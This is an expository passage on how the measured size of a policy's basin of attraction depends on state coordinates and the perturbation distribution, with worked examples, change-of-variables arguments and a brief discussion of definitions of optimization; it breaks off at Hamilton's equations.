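# How the measured size of a policy's basin of attraction depends on state coordinates and on the perturbation distribution

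## What is measured when a policy's basin of attraction is measured

In dynamical systems theory, a basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system settles into a particular long-run behaviour. Physicists and ecologists use basins to describe how large a disturbance a power grid or a forest can take and still recover. Control engineers call the basin a region of attraction and use it to describe the starting states from which a controller reaches its target. A trained policy is a learned rule that maps the state of an environment to an action. It also has a basin when it runs in its environment, and a large basin suggests a robust policy. The basin is a definite set of states, but measuring its size requires choosing coordinates, units and a probability distribution over starting states, and different choices can give very different sizes for the same policy.

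### The closed-loop system and its basin

Write x(t) for the state at time step t and π for the policy. The policy turns the state into an action, and the environment, described by a function f, turns state and action into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

The environment and the policy together form the closed-loop system. For the equation to hold, the state must contain everything that affects the system's future, including the contents of any memory the policy has. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby trajectories converge. When the policy works, the attractor is the target. The basin B is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to that attractor. Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, give a precise definition, in which a state belongs to the basin if every point that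 its trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to lies in the attractor.

For a self-balancing scooter, for example, the state is the rider's tilt θ from vertical and its rate of change θ̇, and the target is the state where both are zero. Gravity pulls a leaning rider further over, while the wheels push back by accelerating underneath. For small tilts, θ̈ = λ²θ − u, where λ depends on the height of the rider's centre of mass and u is the push, which cannot exceed u_max in either direction. Whether the rider stays up depends only on z = θ + θ̇/λ. Since ż = λz − u/λ, even the strongest push can shrink |z| only while |z| is below u_max/λ². If λ is 3 per second and the wheels can accelerate at a fifth of gravity, this limit is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. A policy that pushes in proportion to z, with a large enough gain and capped at u_max, recovers from exactly the states where |z| is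 below the limit.

This basin is a diagonal strip on a plot of tilt against tilt rate. A rider can lean well forward and still recover if the lean is already shrinking fast enough.

An older way to judge stability measures only how fast small deviations from the target die out. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) shows that this can mislead. One of its examples is a marble on a bumpy track immersed in honey, where the curvature of the track at the resting point is a poor guide to how far away the next hilltop is. Another is a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Forest cover C grows back at rate r and dies at rate x while it stays above a critical threshold, and only dies below it. In a drier climate the threshold rises, and the basin of the forested state shrinks towards nothing. But the rate at which small deviations die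 out, r − x, stays the same until the forested state vanishes, so it gives no warning of the loss.

### Raw volume, box fraction and basin probability

People who report a basin's size may mean any of three quantities, and the scooter separates them.

Raw volume is the length, area or higher-dimensional volume of B in the chosen coordinates. For the scooter it is infinite, because the strip extends forever in the small-tilt model. Cutting the strip off at some boundary gives a finite area, but the number depends on the units. Within 0.2 radians of tilt and 0.6 radians per second of tilt rate, the basin covers 0.36 square radians per second, or about 1,180 square degrees per second.

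The box fraction, Vol(B∩Q)/Vol(Q), is the share of a chosen box Q that lies in the basin B. Dividing by the box's volume removes the units. The box fraction is also the probability that a state drawn uniformly from Q lies in the basin.

Basin probability generalizes this to any probability distribution μ over starting states, here called the perturbation distribution. It is the probability μ(B) that a state drawn from μ lies in the basin B. Physicists call it basin stability, and Lindner and Hellmann define it this way, with μ as a model of the perturbations the system will meet. The table gives the scooter's basin probability under four distributions, with the same policy, physics and basin in every row.

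| Distribution of starting states | Probability of recovery |
|---|---|
| Uniform: tilt within ±0.2 rad, rate within ±0.6 rad/s | 0.75 |
| Uniform: tilt within ±0.4 rad, rate within ±1.2 rad/s | 0.44 |
| Uniform: tilt within ±0.2 rad, rate within ±6 rad/s | 0.10 |
| Normal: standard deviations 0.05 rad and 0.15 rad/s | 0.995 |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things, and a reader given only the figure can't tell which. Menck and colleagues write that basin stability is a property of the deterministic system and contains no information about the perturbations that may strike it, and they suggest combining it with a non-uniform distribution where one is known. Their description is true of the basin but less accurate for the measured number, since drawing states uniformly from a box already assumes a distribution, with sharp cutoffs that someone chose. That distribution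 also depends on the coordinates, because a distribution that is uniform in one set of variables is generally not uniform in another.

### Estimating the number by sampling

Nobody can write down the basin of a typical trained policy as a formula. Menck and colleagues faced the same difficulty with networks of a hundred or more coupled chaotic oscillators, each with three variables, so that the state space had at least 300 dimensions. The best algorithms for the volume of a convex body take a number of steps that grows with the fourth power of the dimension, and the basins in question were not even convex. They settled for a relative volume, which anyone who can simulate the system can estimate:

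1. Choose a region Q of finite volume and draw T starting states from it uniformly at random.
2. Run the system from each of them.
3. Count the number M of runs that arrive at the attractor.
4. Report M/T as the estimate of S, the share of Q that lies in the basin.

Each run succeeds independently with probability S, so the estimate has a standard error of √(S(1−S)/T). This error is largest at S = 1/2, and with T = 500 it stays below 0.023 for any S. Neither the dimension of the state space nor the shape of the basin appears in the formula, so the method works for systems where a grid of test points would be infeasible. The same procedure estimates μ(B) for any other distribution that one can sample from.

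The relative error is larger for small basins. At S = 0.01, 500 runs yield about five successes, and the standard error is nearly half of S. For very reliable policies, the formula can understate the error. If all 500 runs succeed, M/T = 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, but a policy that fails from 0.6 per cent of starting states would still succeed in all 500 runs about one time in twenty.

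The standard error covers only the luck of the draw. It does not say whether μ was a sensible choice. Two engineers who test the scooter policy with 500 runs each, one using the distribution in the first row of the table and the other the distribution in the third, would report about 0.75 ± 0.02 and 0.10 ± 0.01. Their results lie dozens of standard errors apart, and more runs would only make each of them surer of a different number. The usual advice on choosing Q does not settle the matter either. Menck and colleagues recommend a region in which S typically exceeds one sixth, because with 500 runs the error is then less than a tenth of the estimate. That is sound statistics, but a region chosen to give a comfortable success rate need not resemble the disturbances that the system will meet. (They did repeat their own experiment with other regions and saw no qualitative change.)

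The right choice of μ depends partly on how one interprets the result. Earlier work cited by Menck and colleagues interpreted a basin's volume as the likelihood of arrival, the chance that a system started at a random state ends up at the attractor. Menck and colleagues proposed interpreting it as the likelihood of return, the chance that a system already at its attractor comes back after a random and possibly large perturbation. They call the two interpretations almost equivalent, and for a fixed μ the calculation is identical, but in practice each needs a different distribution. For the scooter, likelihood of arrival depends on the postures in which people step on, while likelihood of return depends on the potholes and shoves that strike a rider who is already upright. The same policy, with the same basin, could have a high likelihood of arrival and a low likelihood of return, or the reverse.

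The measured size also depends on the time limit and on the tolerance within which a trajectory counts as having arrived. The tester has to choose both because convergence is defined over infinite time, while every test run ends. A scooter that starts just inside the edge of its basin takes a long time to turn back. With a limit of one second, roughly the outermost twentieth of the strip on either side would count as failure even though it belongs to the basin. A loose tolerance can make the basin look too large if the tester counts a run as a success as soon as it touches the target region, because the scooter may pass straight through and fall over on the far side.

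### When the environment or the policy is random

Gusts of wind are random, and many trained policies choose their actions partly by chance. From one and the same starting state the scooter may then recover on one run and fall on the next, so that the state is neither simply inside the basin nor outside it. Lindner and Hellmann replace the yes-or-no question with a number q(x) between 0 and 1 for each state x. It measures how likely a trajectory from x is to be found in the target set, over a stated span of time. The size of the basin becomes the average of these numbers under the perturbation distribution,

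b = ∫ q(x) ρ(x) dx,

where ρ is the probability density of μ. In a deterministic system, under suitable conditions, q(x) approaches 1 inside the basin and 0 outside as the time span grows, and the formula reduces to μ(B).

Estimating this average takes no more work than before. One draws a starting state from μ, runs the system for a random length of time, and checks whether it is in the target set at the end. The run can have a fixed chance ε of stopping at every step, which makes the expected time horizon 1/ε, or the stopping time can be uniform over a fixed interval. Each run is again a Bernoulli trial, so the formula for the standard error still applies. One can reuse the same recorded trajectories for several target sets, but the errors of the resulting estimates are then correlated.

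The time horizon matters far more here than in the deterministic case, because noise can eventually drive a system out of almost any target set. Lindner and Hellmann work out a simple model in which a system that starts in the target set leaves it with probability p at every step and never comes back. Its score is

q = ε / (1 − (1−ε)(1−p)).

If p is one in a thousand, the score is 0.91 with an expected horizon of 100 steps and 0.09 with an expected horizon of 10,000 steps. For a controller that acts 100 times a second, those horizons are 1 second and 100 seconds.

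Averaging also gives the same score, 0.5, to a policy that always recovers from half of the starting states and never from the rest, and to a policy that recovers half the time from every state. The difference matters for safety, and detecting it requires repeated runs from the same state.

### Why the size of a basin came to matter for defining optimization

One definition of optimization also depends on basin size. In *The ground of optimization*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Flint (2020) calls a system optimizing if it tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when perturbed along the way. Flint treats the optimizer and what it optimizes as one physical system, much as control theory treats policy and environment as one closed loop. A house under construction and its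 builders together form an optimizing system, because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

A later review of the essay pointed out that this is the standard notion of an attractor, and that the clause about perturbations adds nothing because a system pushed to another point of its basin converges from there by definition. Flint had also noted how close the two ideas are. The definition does add a comparison of sizes, which drew the strongest objections from the essay's readers. One objected that the definition doesn't fix the extent of the two sets or their relative size. Flint had ruled out a capped bottle of water because the target set (all the water inside) is no smaller than the basin. The reader imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room,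 every water molecule would end up in the bottle, and whether this counts as optimization would seem to depend on which configurations one chooses to call the basin.

Part of this objection can be answered. If the basin is the set of all states that converge to the target, it is not a matter of choice once the dynamics and the target are given, and the one-way cap has a larger basin than the ordinary one. Flint's main example shows that one can even be mistaken about the basin. A program finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)², and Flint takes its basin to be every number the computer can represent. But with a fixed step size of 0.01, a start at −1 leads to the negative root, and any start larger than about 7.2 in absolute value diverges.

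The rest of the objection stands, because "larger" still requires a measure. Another reader suggested adding any number of dummy variables to a system's description, each of which resets to zero after one step. The basin's raw volume then grows without limit while the target stays the same size, so a trivial system looks like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. The box fraction doesn't change, provided that the box also extends along the dummy variables, because the basin and the box then grow by the same factor.

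In *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod argued that counting states cannot rank the target and the basin by size in an infinite space, because a small interval around a square root contains as many numbers as the whole positive line from which the algorithm may start. Even in a finite space, DragonGod argued, the number of configurations is the wrong quantity, since one would expect a system to move from an improbable set to a probable one anyway. The intuition that the basin is the bigger set rests on an unstated uniform distribution. Flint's essay calls the universe as a whole at most an "extremely weak optimizing system" because a configuration drawn at random would almost certainly be a near-uniform gas already, so the target fills nearly the whole basin. This argument holds only if the draw gives every configuration equal weight.

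Using probability instead of volume makes the comparison well defined, but the result still depends on the observer's choice of distribution μ. The target lies inside its own basin, so it can't be more probable than the basin under any distribution. How much less probable it is depends entirely on μ. If μ is concentrated near the target, the two sets have almost equal probability, and if μ is spread widely over the basin, the target's probability is negligible. μ also has to describe where the system might start, not where it ends up, because a successful optimizer is very likely to end up in its target, which would then not count as small.

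Flint's essay proposes grading systems by robustness rather than total volume, measuring the number of dimensions along which a system can be disturbed and the magnitude of disturbance it can absorb in each. Magnitudes also depend on units, and comparing a push in metres with a push in metres per second requires a conversion factor. To address the worry that every real system eventually runs down, the essay suggests judging convergence only up to a stated time, a limit that any sampling test must also set. The research group Dovetail reports in its wiki page *Defining optimization* that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety theory concerned with what agents and optimizers are. Dovetail is willing to count plain attractors as optimizers, though dull ones.

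## What a change of coordinates does to a basin's size

Suppose a policy brakes a trolley that always starts at the same distance from a wall, at a speed between 0.1 and 10 metres per second. The trolley stops in time if it starts below 5 m/s and hits the wall otherwise, so the basin is the set of speeds below 5 m/s. If an engineer tests the policy by drawing starting speeds uniformly, it will succeed in 49 per cent of runs. Drawing kinetic energies uniformly over the corresponding range will give 25 per cent, and drawing the logarithm of speed uniformly will give 85 per cent.

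| Coordinate (trolley of 1 kg) | Full range | Range inside the basin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v, in m/s | 0.1 to 10 | 0.1 to 5 | 49% |
| Kinetic energy v²/2, in joules | 0.005 to 50 | 0.005 to 12.5 | 25% |
| log₁₀ v | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0.70 | 85% |

All three engineers sample uniformly between the same slowest and fastest starts. Sampling by energy puts half the starts above 7.1 m/s, where the policy fails, and sampling by the logarithm puts half below 1 m/s, where it succeeds easily. The logarithmic result is also sensitive to the slowest speed tested. Lowering that limit to 0.001 m/s raises its share of successful starts to 92 per cent and changes the other two shares by less than a percentage point.

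### The change-of-variables rule

Let g be the function that converts old coordinates x into new coordinates y = g(x). It must be invertible, so that different states have different coordinates, and both g and its inverse must be differentiable. Kinetic energy is a valid coordinate here only because the trolley never rolls backwards. Otherwise, velocities of +3 and −3 m/s would have the same kinetic energy.

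In one dimension, a change of coordinates g turns a short interval of length dx around x into one of length about |g′(x)| dx, so the length of the basin B in the new coordinate is ∫_B |g′(x)| dx. For the energy of a one-kilogram trolley, g(v) = v²/2 and g′(v) = v. The basin's share is therefore ∫v dv from 0.1 to 5 divided by ∫v dv from 0.1 to 10, which is 24.99/99.99, or about 25 per cent.

In two dimensions, cut the basin into small rectangles with sides dx₁ and dx₂. Close up, g is nearly linear, so it turns each rectangle into something very close to a parallelogram. The edges of the parallelogram are the vectors (∂g₁/∂x₁, ∂g₂/∂x₁) dx₁ and (∂g₁/∂x₂, ∂g₂/∂x₂) dx₂. The area of a parallelogram is the absolute value of the determinant of its edge vectors, which here is |det Dg(x)| dx₁dx₂, where Dg is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. As the rectangles shrink, the error shrinks faster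 than their area, and the sum over all of them becomes an integral. The argument is the same in any number of dimensions:

vol(g(B)) = ∫_B |det Dg(x)| dx.

The Jacobian factor |det Dg(x)| is the volume of a tiny neighbourhood of x after the change of coordinates divided by its volume before.

A change of units, or any other linear change, has the same Jacobian factor everywhere, so it scales all volumes equally and the share of a region that lies in the basin stays the same. A share can change only if the factor varies from place to place, as it commonly does with polar coordinates. The factor is r when converting from distance r and bearing φ to ordinary x and y. Suppose a robot can reach a charging station only from within half a metre. It succeeds half the time if a tester draws the starting distance uniformly up to one metre and the bearing uniformly around the circle, but only a quarter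 of the time if the tester draws points uniformly from the same disc of floor.

### Choosing coordinates is choosing weights

Take a region Q of starting states and sample uniformly from it in the new coordinates. By the change-of-variables rule, the chance of landing in the basin is

∫_{B∩Q} |det Dg(x)| dx / ∫_Q |det Dg(x)| dx.

Sampling uniformly in the new coordinates gives the basin probability in the old coordinates under a density proportional to the Jacobian factor. For example, drawing energies uniformly means drawing speeds with a density proportional to v, which makes speeds near 10 m/s a hundred times as likely as speeds near 0.1 m/s. Drawing log speed uniformly means drawing speeds with a density proportional to 1/v, which makes speeds near 10 m/s one hundredth as likely as speeds near 0.1 m/s.

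An engineer can therefore estimate what another engineer would have measured without running new simulations. Runs with uniformly drawn speeds estimate the energy figure if each run is weighted in proportion to v, and the logarithmic figure if each is weighted in proportion to 1/v. Reweighting loses some precision because a few heavily weighted runs dominate the estimate. The usual rule of thumb for the effective number of runs is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, which for 500 runs gives about 380 for the energy figure and about 110 for the logarithmic one.

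Changing coordinates can change a basin's measured size by a factor that grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A machine with ten joints might recover only if every joint starts below 5 m/s. If each joint's speed is drawn independently from the trolley's range, the basin probability is 0.09 per cent for uniform speeds, 20 per cent for uniform log speeds, and about one in a million for uniform energies. In 500 runs, the engineer using log speeds would see about a hundred recoveries, and the engineer using energies would almost certainly see none.

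The equivalence also runs the other way: for any positive density on a box, there are coordinates in which that density is uniform. In one dimension the new coordinate is the cumulative distribution function, which records for each state the probability of drawing a smaller value. Rosenblatt (1952), in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, gave the version for several dimensions. It takes the coordinates one at a time:

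1. Set z₁ to the probability that the first coordinate is at most x₁.
2. Set z₂ to the probability that the second coordinate is at most x₂, given that the first equals x₁.
3. Continue in this way, conditioning each coordinate on all the earlier ones.

Each z is thus a quantile. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes it as the place where a coordinate landed in its predicted distribution, given everything seen so far. Every z lies between 0 and 1, so the transform maps the box to a unit cube.

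Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give a proof that the result is uniform, and it takes only a few lines. Since z₁ depends on x₁ alone, z₂ on x₁ and x₂ alone, and so on, the matrix of partial derivatives has zeros on one side of its diagonal. Its determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the density of one coordinate given the earlier ones, and by the chain rule of probability their product is the full density p(x). The Jacobian factor is therefore p(x) itself, and the change-of-variables rule gives

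vol(R(B)) = ∫_B p(x) dx = μ(B),

where R is Rosenblatt's transform and μ is the distribution with density p. Volume in the new coordinates *is* probability under the old distribution.

For example, the density x₁ + x₂ on the unit square is highest at the top right corner. The transform gives z₁ = (x₁² + x₁)/2 and z₂ = (2x₁x₂ + x₂²)/(2x₁ + 1). The diagonal derivatives are (2x₁ + 1)/2 and 2(x₁ + x₂)/(2x₁ + 1), and their product is the original density, x₁ + x₂. The self-balancing scooter is a simpler case, because its tilt and tilt rate were independent in the test that drew them from normal distributions. Replacing each by its quantile turns the plane of tilts and rates into a unit square, and the scooter's basin covers 99.5 per cent of the square's area.

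The transform depends on the order of the coordinates, so k coordinates allow k! versions. Rosenblatt, who had statistical tests in mind, acknowledged the suspicion that an experimenter might try them all and report the one that gave the desired result. The order changes the basin's shape and the distance from the target to its edge, but the basin's volume is μ(B) in every version. *Making rare events typical in d-dimensional chaotic maps* (2025), which uses the transform to change the coordinates of a dynamical system, also notes that the resulting map is not unique.

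Moser's theorem applies to state spaces other than boxes, and it lets the new coordinates cover the same space as the old. Moser proved it for closed surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives. *Moser's Theorem on Manifolds with Corners* (Bruveris, Michor and colleagues, 2018) extended it to bounded spaces with edges and corners, including closed boxes. On any such connected space, a smooth invertible map of the space to itself can turn any smooth positive density into any other with the same total. The new coordinates can therefore run over exactly the same box as the old. *Diffeomorphisms and volume-preserving embeddings of noncompact manifolds* (Greene and Shiohama, 1979) showed that on unbounded spaces the two densities must also behave alike towards infinity. A plane has infinite area and a probability distribution has a total of one, so no relabelling of the whole plane makes a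 normal distribution uniform on it. Rosenblatt's transform avoids this problem by mapping the plane to the unit square.

Distributions are still slightly more general than coordinates. If the density is zero somewhere, Rosenblatt's transform collapses that part of the space, so *Solutions of the Multivariate Inverse Frobenius–Perron Problem* (2021) uses a generalized inverse. If a tester starts every fifth run from exactly the same posture, the distribution has no density, and no change of coordinates makes it uniform.

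For the distributions that testers normally use, dependence on coordinates is the same thing as dependence on the perturbation distribution. If one engineer samples the trolley's speed uniformly and another samples its energy uniformly, they are making different assumptions about how often it will start fast.

### When the distribution moves with the coordinates

The trolley's three figures differ because each engineer starts again with a new uniform distribution. Suppose instead that they agree on a distribution μ and rewrite it whenever they change coordinates. The rewritten distribution is the push-forward of μ, written g_#μ, and it assigns to any set of new labels the probability that μ assigned to the states behind those labels. Since g is invertible, the states behind the labels g(B) are exactly those in B, and so

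g_#μ(g(B)) = μ(g⁻¹(g(B))) = μ(B).

This argument uses no derivatives, so it holds for any invertible relabelling, smooth or not, as long as the sets involved have well-defined probabilities. If g and its inverse are continuous, g(B) is also the basin of the same attractor in the new coordinates, because a trajectory approaches the attractor in one set of coordinates exactly when it does in the other. For example, in a sampling test, converting 500 recorded starting speeds into energies doesn't change which of the 500 runs succeeded.

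Where the push-forward has a density, that density is the old one divided by the Jacobian factor. As Papamakarios and colleagues explain, the probability in a small neighbourhood has to stay the same, so the density falls where the change of coordinates stretches space and rises where it compresses space. If speeds are uniformly distributed, for example, the density of the energies is proportional to 1/√E, which is highest at low energies, but the chance of an energy below 12.5 joules is still 49 per cent.

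By the push-forward argument, every invertible map preserves basin stability. *Resilience of Dynamical Systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021), a review of measures of how well a system withstands disturbance, seems to contradict this. It states that neither basin stability nor the box fraction (its "latitude in volume") is invariant under a change of coordinates, but that volume-preserving maps preserve both if one also transforms the region of interest or the density. The two statements agree once one accounts for how the region or the density is transformed.

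To compute the box fraction in new coordinates, one maps each point of the region Q through g and measures volumes in the image g(Q). The fraction generally changes unless the Jacobian factor is constant on Q. Volume-preserving maps, whose factor is 1, and changes of units, whose factor is some other constant, therefore leave the fraction unchanged.

With basin stability, one can carry a density ρ across in two ways. One can keep its value at each state, or one can keep the probability of each neighbourhood, which means dividing by the Jacobian factor. Keeping the values gives

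∫_{g(B)} ρ(g⁻¹(y)) dy = ∫_B ρ(x) |det Dg(x)| dx,

which equals the original basin stability for every basin only if the factor is 1 wherever ρ is positive. This is the reading on which Krakovská and colleagues are right, but it sits badly with their own definition, which requires a density to integrate to one. The trolley's uniform density over speeds has the value 1/9.9. Carried over unchanged to the energy scale, which is 49.995 joules long, it integrates to 5.05. Dividing by 5.05 to repair the total gives a basin stability of 25 per cent, because the repair has replaced uniform speeds with uniform energies. With the Jacobian factor included, the answer is 49 per cent in every coordinate system.

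Their proviso about transforming the region also matters in practice, even for linear changes of coordinates. The scooter recovers from 75 per cent of states with tilt within ±0.2 radians and tilt rate within ±0.6 radians per second. The same states can be described by the tilt θ and the combination z = θ + θ̇/λ, which determines whether the rider stays up. In these coordinates the old box becomes a slanted parallelogram, and the basin still covers 75 per cent of it because the Jacobian factor is constant. But testers usually prefer upright boxes, and the smallest one that contains the parallelogram has θ within ±0.2 and z within ±0.4. The basin, |z| < 0.2, covers only half of that box.

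Whether to push a distribution forward or choose a new one after a change of coordinates depends on what the distribution represents. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz et al., 2016) describes μ as encoding what is known about which perturbations are relevant and how likely they are. On that description, μ has to be pushed forward, because recording energy instead of speed doesn't change how often potholes occur. If a tester chose a uniform distribution for lack of anything better, it encodes no such knowledge to preserve, and the measured basin size depends on the choice of coordinates.

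### Two policies with known basins

Rankings are often of more interest than sizes, and a pair of systems with exact basins shows how easily they reverse. Let the state consist of a displacement x in metres and a temperature deviation y in kelvin, and let a policy produce the closed-loop dynamics

ẋ = −x(1 − x²/a²),  ẏ = −y(1 − y²/b²).

The bracket is positive when |x| < a, so x shrinks to zero, and negative when |x| > a, so x grows. The same holds for y and b, so the basin of the target x = y = 0 is the rectangle |x| < a, |y| < b. Policy A has a = 1 and b = 8, so it tolerates heat but not displacement. Policy B has a = 3 and b = 2.

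| Measure of size | Policy A | Policy B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, x in metres | 32 | 24 | A |
| Area, x in centimetres | 3,200 | 2,400 | A |
| Fraction of the box \|x\| ≤ 3, \|y\| ≤ 8 | 1/3 | 1/4 | A |
| Fraction of the box \|x\| ≤ 3, \|y\| ≤ 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |
| Area, with x + x³ in place of x | 64 | 240 | B |
| Distance to threshold, x in metres | 1 | 2 | B |
| Distance to threshold, x in centimetres | 8 | 2 | A |

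Halving the temperature range of the box reverses the ranking without any change of coordinates. The smaller box leaves out the states with |y| between 4 and 8. Policy A recovers from a third of those states, but policy B recovers from none.

The force in a spring that stiffens as it stretches can follow the formula u = x + x³, so an engineer who records the load on such a spring instead of its length would be using u as the coordinate. The Jacobian factor, 1 + 3x², rises from 1 at the centre to 28 at x = 3. The change therefore expands policy B's basin, which extends to large displacements, more than policy A's. The edges of A's basin move from ±1 to ±2 and those of B's from ±3 to ±30. Converting the taller box as well, to |u| ≤ 30 and |y| ≤ 8, gives fractions of 1/15 for A and 1/4 for B, compared with 1/3 and 1/4 before. A tester who transformed the original uniform distribution into the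 new coordinates, instead of sampling uniformly in u, would still get 1/3 and 1/4.

Distance to threshold is the shortest distance from the attractor to the edge of its basin. For these rectangles it is the smaller of a and b, once metres and kelvin are put on a common scale. With x in metres, the nearest edge of A's basin is 1 away in the x direction, and the nearest edge of B's is 2 away in the y (temperature) direction. With x in centimetres, the x edges are 100 and 300 away, so the nearest edge of each basin is in the y direction, 8 away for A and 2 away for B. A's distance is greater than B's whenever one metre counts for more than two kelvin. A change of units can therefore reverse a ranking by distance, but not a ranking by volume, because it multiplies all volumes by the same constant.

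Krakovská and colleagues state that distance to threshold is invariant under maps that preserve ordinary Euclidean distance, such as rotations. Almost none of the changes an engineer would make in a state space that mixes kinds of quantity are maps of this type. They still judge that distance to threshold gives the safest information, because every state closer to the attractor than this distance is certain to return. One of their examples is a flower-shaped basin whose edge lies at a radius of 1 + ε + cos 7φ in the direction φ. For small ε its area is about 4.7, but between the petals the edge comes within ε of the attractor. A tiny push can therefore cause failure even when the basin is large, and measuring the basin's volume would not detect this.

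### What holds in all coordinates

A smooth change of coordinates can't turn a basin of zero volume into one of positive volume, or the reverse. If B has zero volume, the integral of the Jacobian factor over it is zero. If B has positive volume, the integral is positive, because the factor of an invertible map with a differentiable inverse is never zero. With its motor off, for example, the scooter comes to rest upright only from states whose tilt and tilt rate satisfy θ̇ = −λθ exactly. These states form a line, which has no area in any smooth coordinates, so a random start will almost surely miss it. With any motor power at all, a suitable policy widens the line into a strip. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, calls a set an attractor only if the states that converge to it have positive measure, and remarks that it "doesn't really matter" which measure one uses, because the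 definition depends only on whether the measure is zero or positive.

A change of coordinates also preserves the rate at which the share of states outside the basin shrinks close to the attractor. Podvigina and Ashwin (2010), in *On local attraction properties and a stability index for heteroclinic connections*, study attractors that repel some of the states right next to them. They draw a ball of radius ε around a point of the attractor and measure the share of it that lies outside the basin. If that share shrinks like ε^σ, the exponent σ is their stability index. Suppose the failing states near a target at the origin of a plane form a cusp, the region |y| < x² with x positive. The cusp takes up about 0.21ε of the ball, so the index is 1. Doubling the scale of x reduces the share to about 0.05ε, but the exponent is still 1.

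The proof bounds the Jacobian factor. Near any point, a smooth invertible map stretches or shrinks lengths and volumes by at most a fixed factor, so it changes the share by at most a constant multiple, which does not affect an exponent as ε goes to zero. But the index is of little use for ranking working controllers, because it is infinite whenever the target attracts every state in some neighbourhood, no matter how small.

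Containment gives a ranking that holds for everyone. If the basin of one policy lies inside the basin of another, then

μ(B₂) = μ(B₁) + μ(B₂ \ B₁) ≥ μ(B₁)

for every distribution μ, where B₂ \ B₁ is the set of states from which only the second policy recovers. Relabelling the states doesn't affect which set contains which, so the larger basin is at least as large in all coordinates too. A policy with a = 1 and b = 2 in the example above would have a basin inside both A's and B's, and no choice of distribution could make it look better than either. Likewise, more powerful wheels give the scooter a wider strip that contains the old one.

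A and B themselves are not nested. Subtracting the states from which both recover leaves

μ(B_A) − μ(B_B) = μ(B_A \ B_B) − μ(B_B \ B_A),

so the ranking depends only on the states about which the policies differ. Policy A alone handles small displacements with temperature deviations between 2 and 8 kelvin. Policy B alone handles displacements between 1 and 3 metres with small temperature deviations. Whenever both sets of differences have positive volume, some distributions favour one policy and some favour the other. To make A win, spread a probability of 1 − ε over the states that only A handles, with ε below one half, and spread the rest over the whole box. A then leads by at least 1 − 2ε. Swapping the roles makes B win. Both distributions give every part of the box some weight, so neither tester could be accused of ignoring any state.

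The measured size of a single basin can also be set to any number s strictly between 0 and 1, but not to 0 or 1, if the basin and its complement both have positive volume within the box. Spreading probability s evenly over the basin and 1 − s evenly over the rest of the box gives a basin probability of s. For policy A in the taller box, raising the basin probability from 1/3 to 0.9 takes a density 18 times as high inside the basin as outside. This density jumps at the basin's edge, but a smooth positive density can also give probability s. It can be made by mixing, in the right proportion, a smooth positive density that gives the basin a probability below s and another that gives it a probability above s. By the theorem of Bruveris and colleagues, the same box then has smooth coordinates in which the mixture is uniform and the box fraction is exactly s.

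The trolley's figure varied between 25 and 85 per cent across speed, energy and log speed, which are all ordinary coordinates, so the problem remains even if nobody would use coordinates built around the answer. Physics narrows the choice for some systems. In classical mechanics, volume in positions and momenta has a special status, and Vanpoucke and Wenmackers (2021), in *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems*, used a uniform distribution over it to work out how a mass balanced on a dome will move. For other systems, comparing basin sizes requires some other agreed reference.

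The more unevenly a change of coordinates stretches the box, the more it can change a box fraction. Suppose the Jacobian factor lies between m and M throughout the box. The change then multiplies the volumes of the basin and of the failing states each by a factor between m and M, so the odds of success (the fraction inside the basin divided by the fraction outside) can rise or fall by a factor of at most M/m. For x + x³ on |x| ≤ 3, this limit is 28, and policy A's odds in the taller box fell by a factor of 7, from 1/2 to 1/14. If the ratio is close to 1, as it is for a slightly nonlinear sensor, the choice of coordinates hardly matters. But when a change stretches each coordinate separately, the ratios multiply. For the machine with ten joints, going from speeds to energies has a ratio of 100 per joint, so the limit is 10²⁰.

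## The volume that classical mechanics singles out

For mechanical systems, one candidate for a non-arbitrary measure is volume in positions and momenta, here called canonical volume. It does not depend on the choice of position coordinates, and the canonical volume of a set of states stays constant as those states evolve without friction or motors. Volume in positions and velocities generally has neither property.

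### Why the position coordinates do not matter

Let q be a machine's n position coordinates, such as its joint angles, and let q̇ be their velocities. The kinetic energy is ½q̇ᵀM(q)q̇, where the mass matrix M(q) describes the machine's inertia in configuration q. The momenta are p = M(q)q̇, and canonical volume is ordinary volume in the 2n coordinates (q, p).

*Rate of Entropy Production in Stochastic Mechanical Systems* (Chirikjian, 2021) gives a short proof that this volume is the same in any position coordinates. If J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the new positions with respect to the old, the new velocities are Jq̇. The kinetic energy must be the same in both coordinate systems, so the new momenta are J⁻ᵀp. The change of coordinates therefore multiplies the volume of a small region of positions by |det J| and divides the volume of the matching region of momenta by the same factor.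 The new momenta also depend on the old positions, but this only shears the region, which doesn't change its volume.

If an engineer records the stiffening spring's position as u = x + x³ instead of the length x, then near x = 3 both distances and velocities become 28 times as large, and area in position and velocity grows by a factor of 784. The momentum conjugate to u is 1/28 of the momentum conjugate to x, so canonical area stays the same.

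The result covers changes of position coordinates in which the momenta are transformed to match, but not changes to the momentum alone, such as replacing it with its logarithm. It therefore supports the figure of 49 per cent for the policy's share in the dispute over the braking trolley, because uniform momentum means uniform speed at a given distance from the wall.

### Liouville's theorem

A machine without friction or motors obeys Hamilton's equations,

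q̇ᵢ = ∂H/∂pᵢ,  ṗᵢ = −∂H/∂qᵢ,

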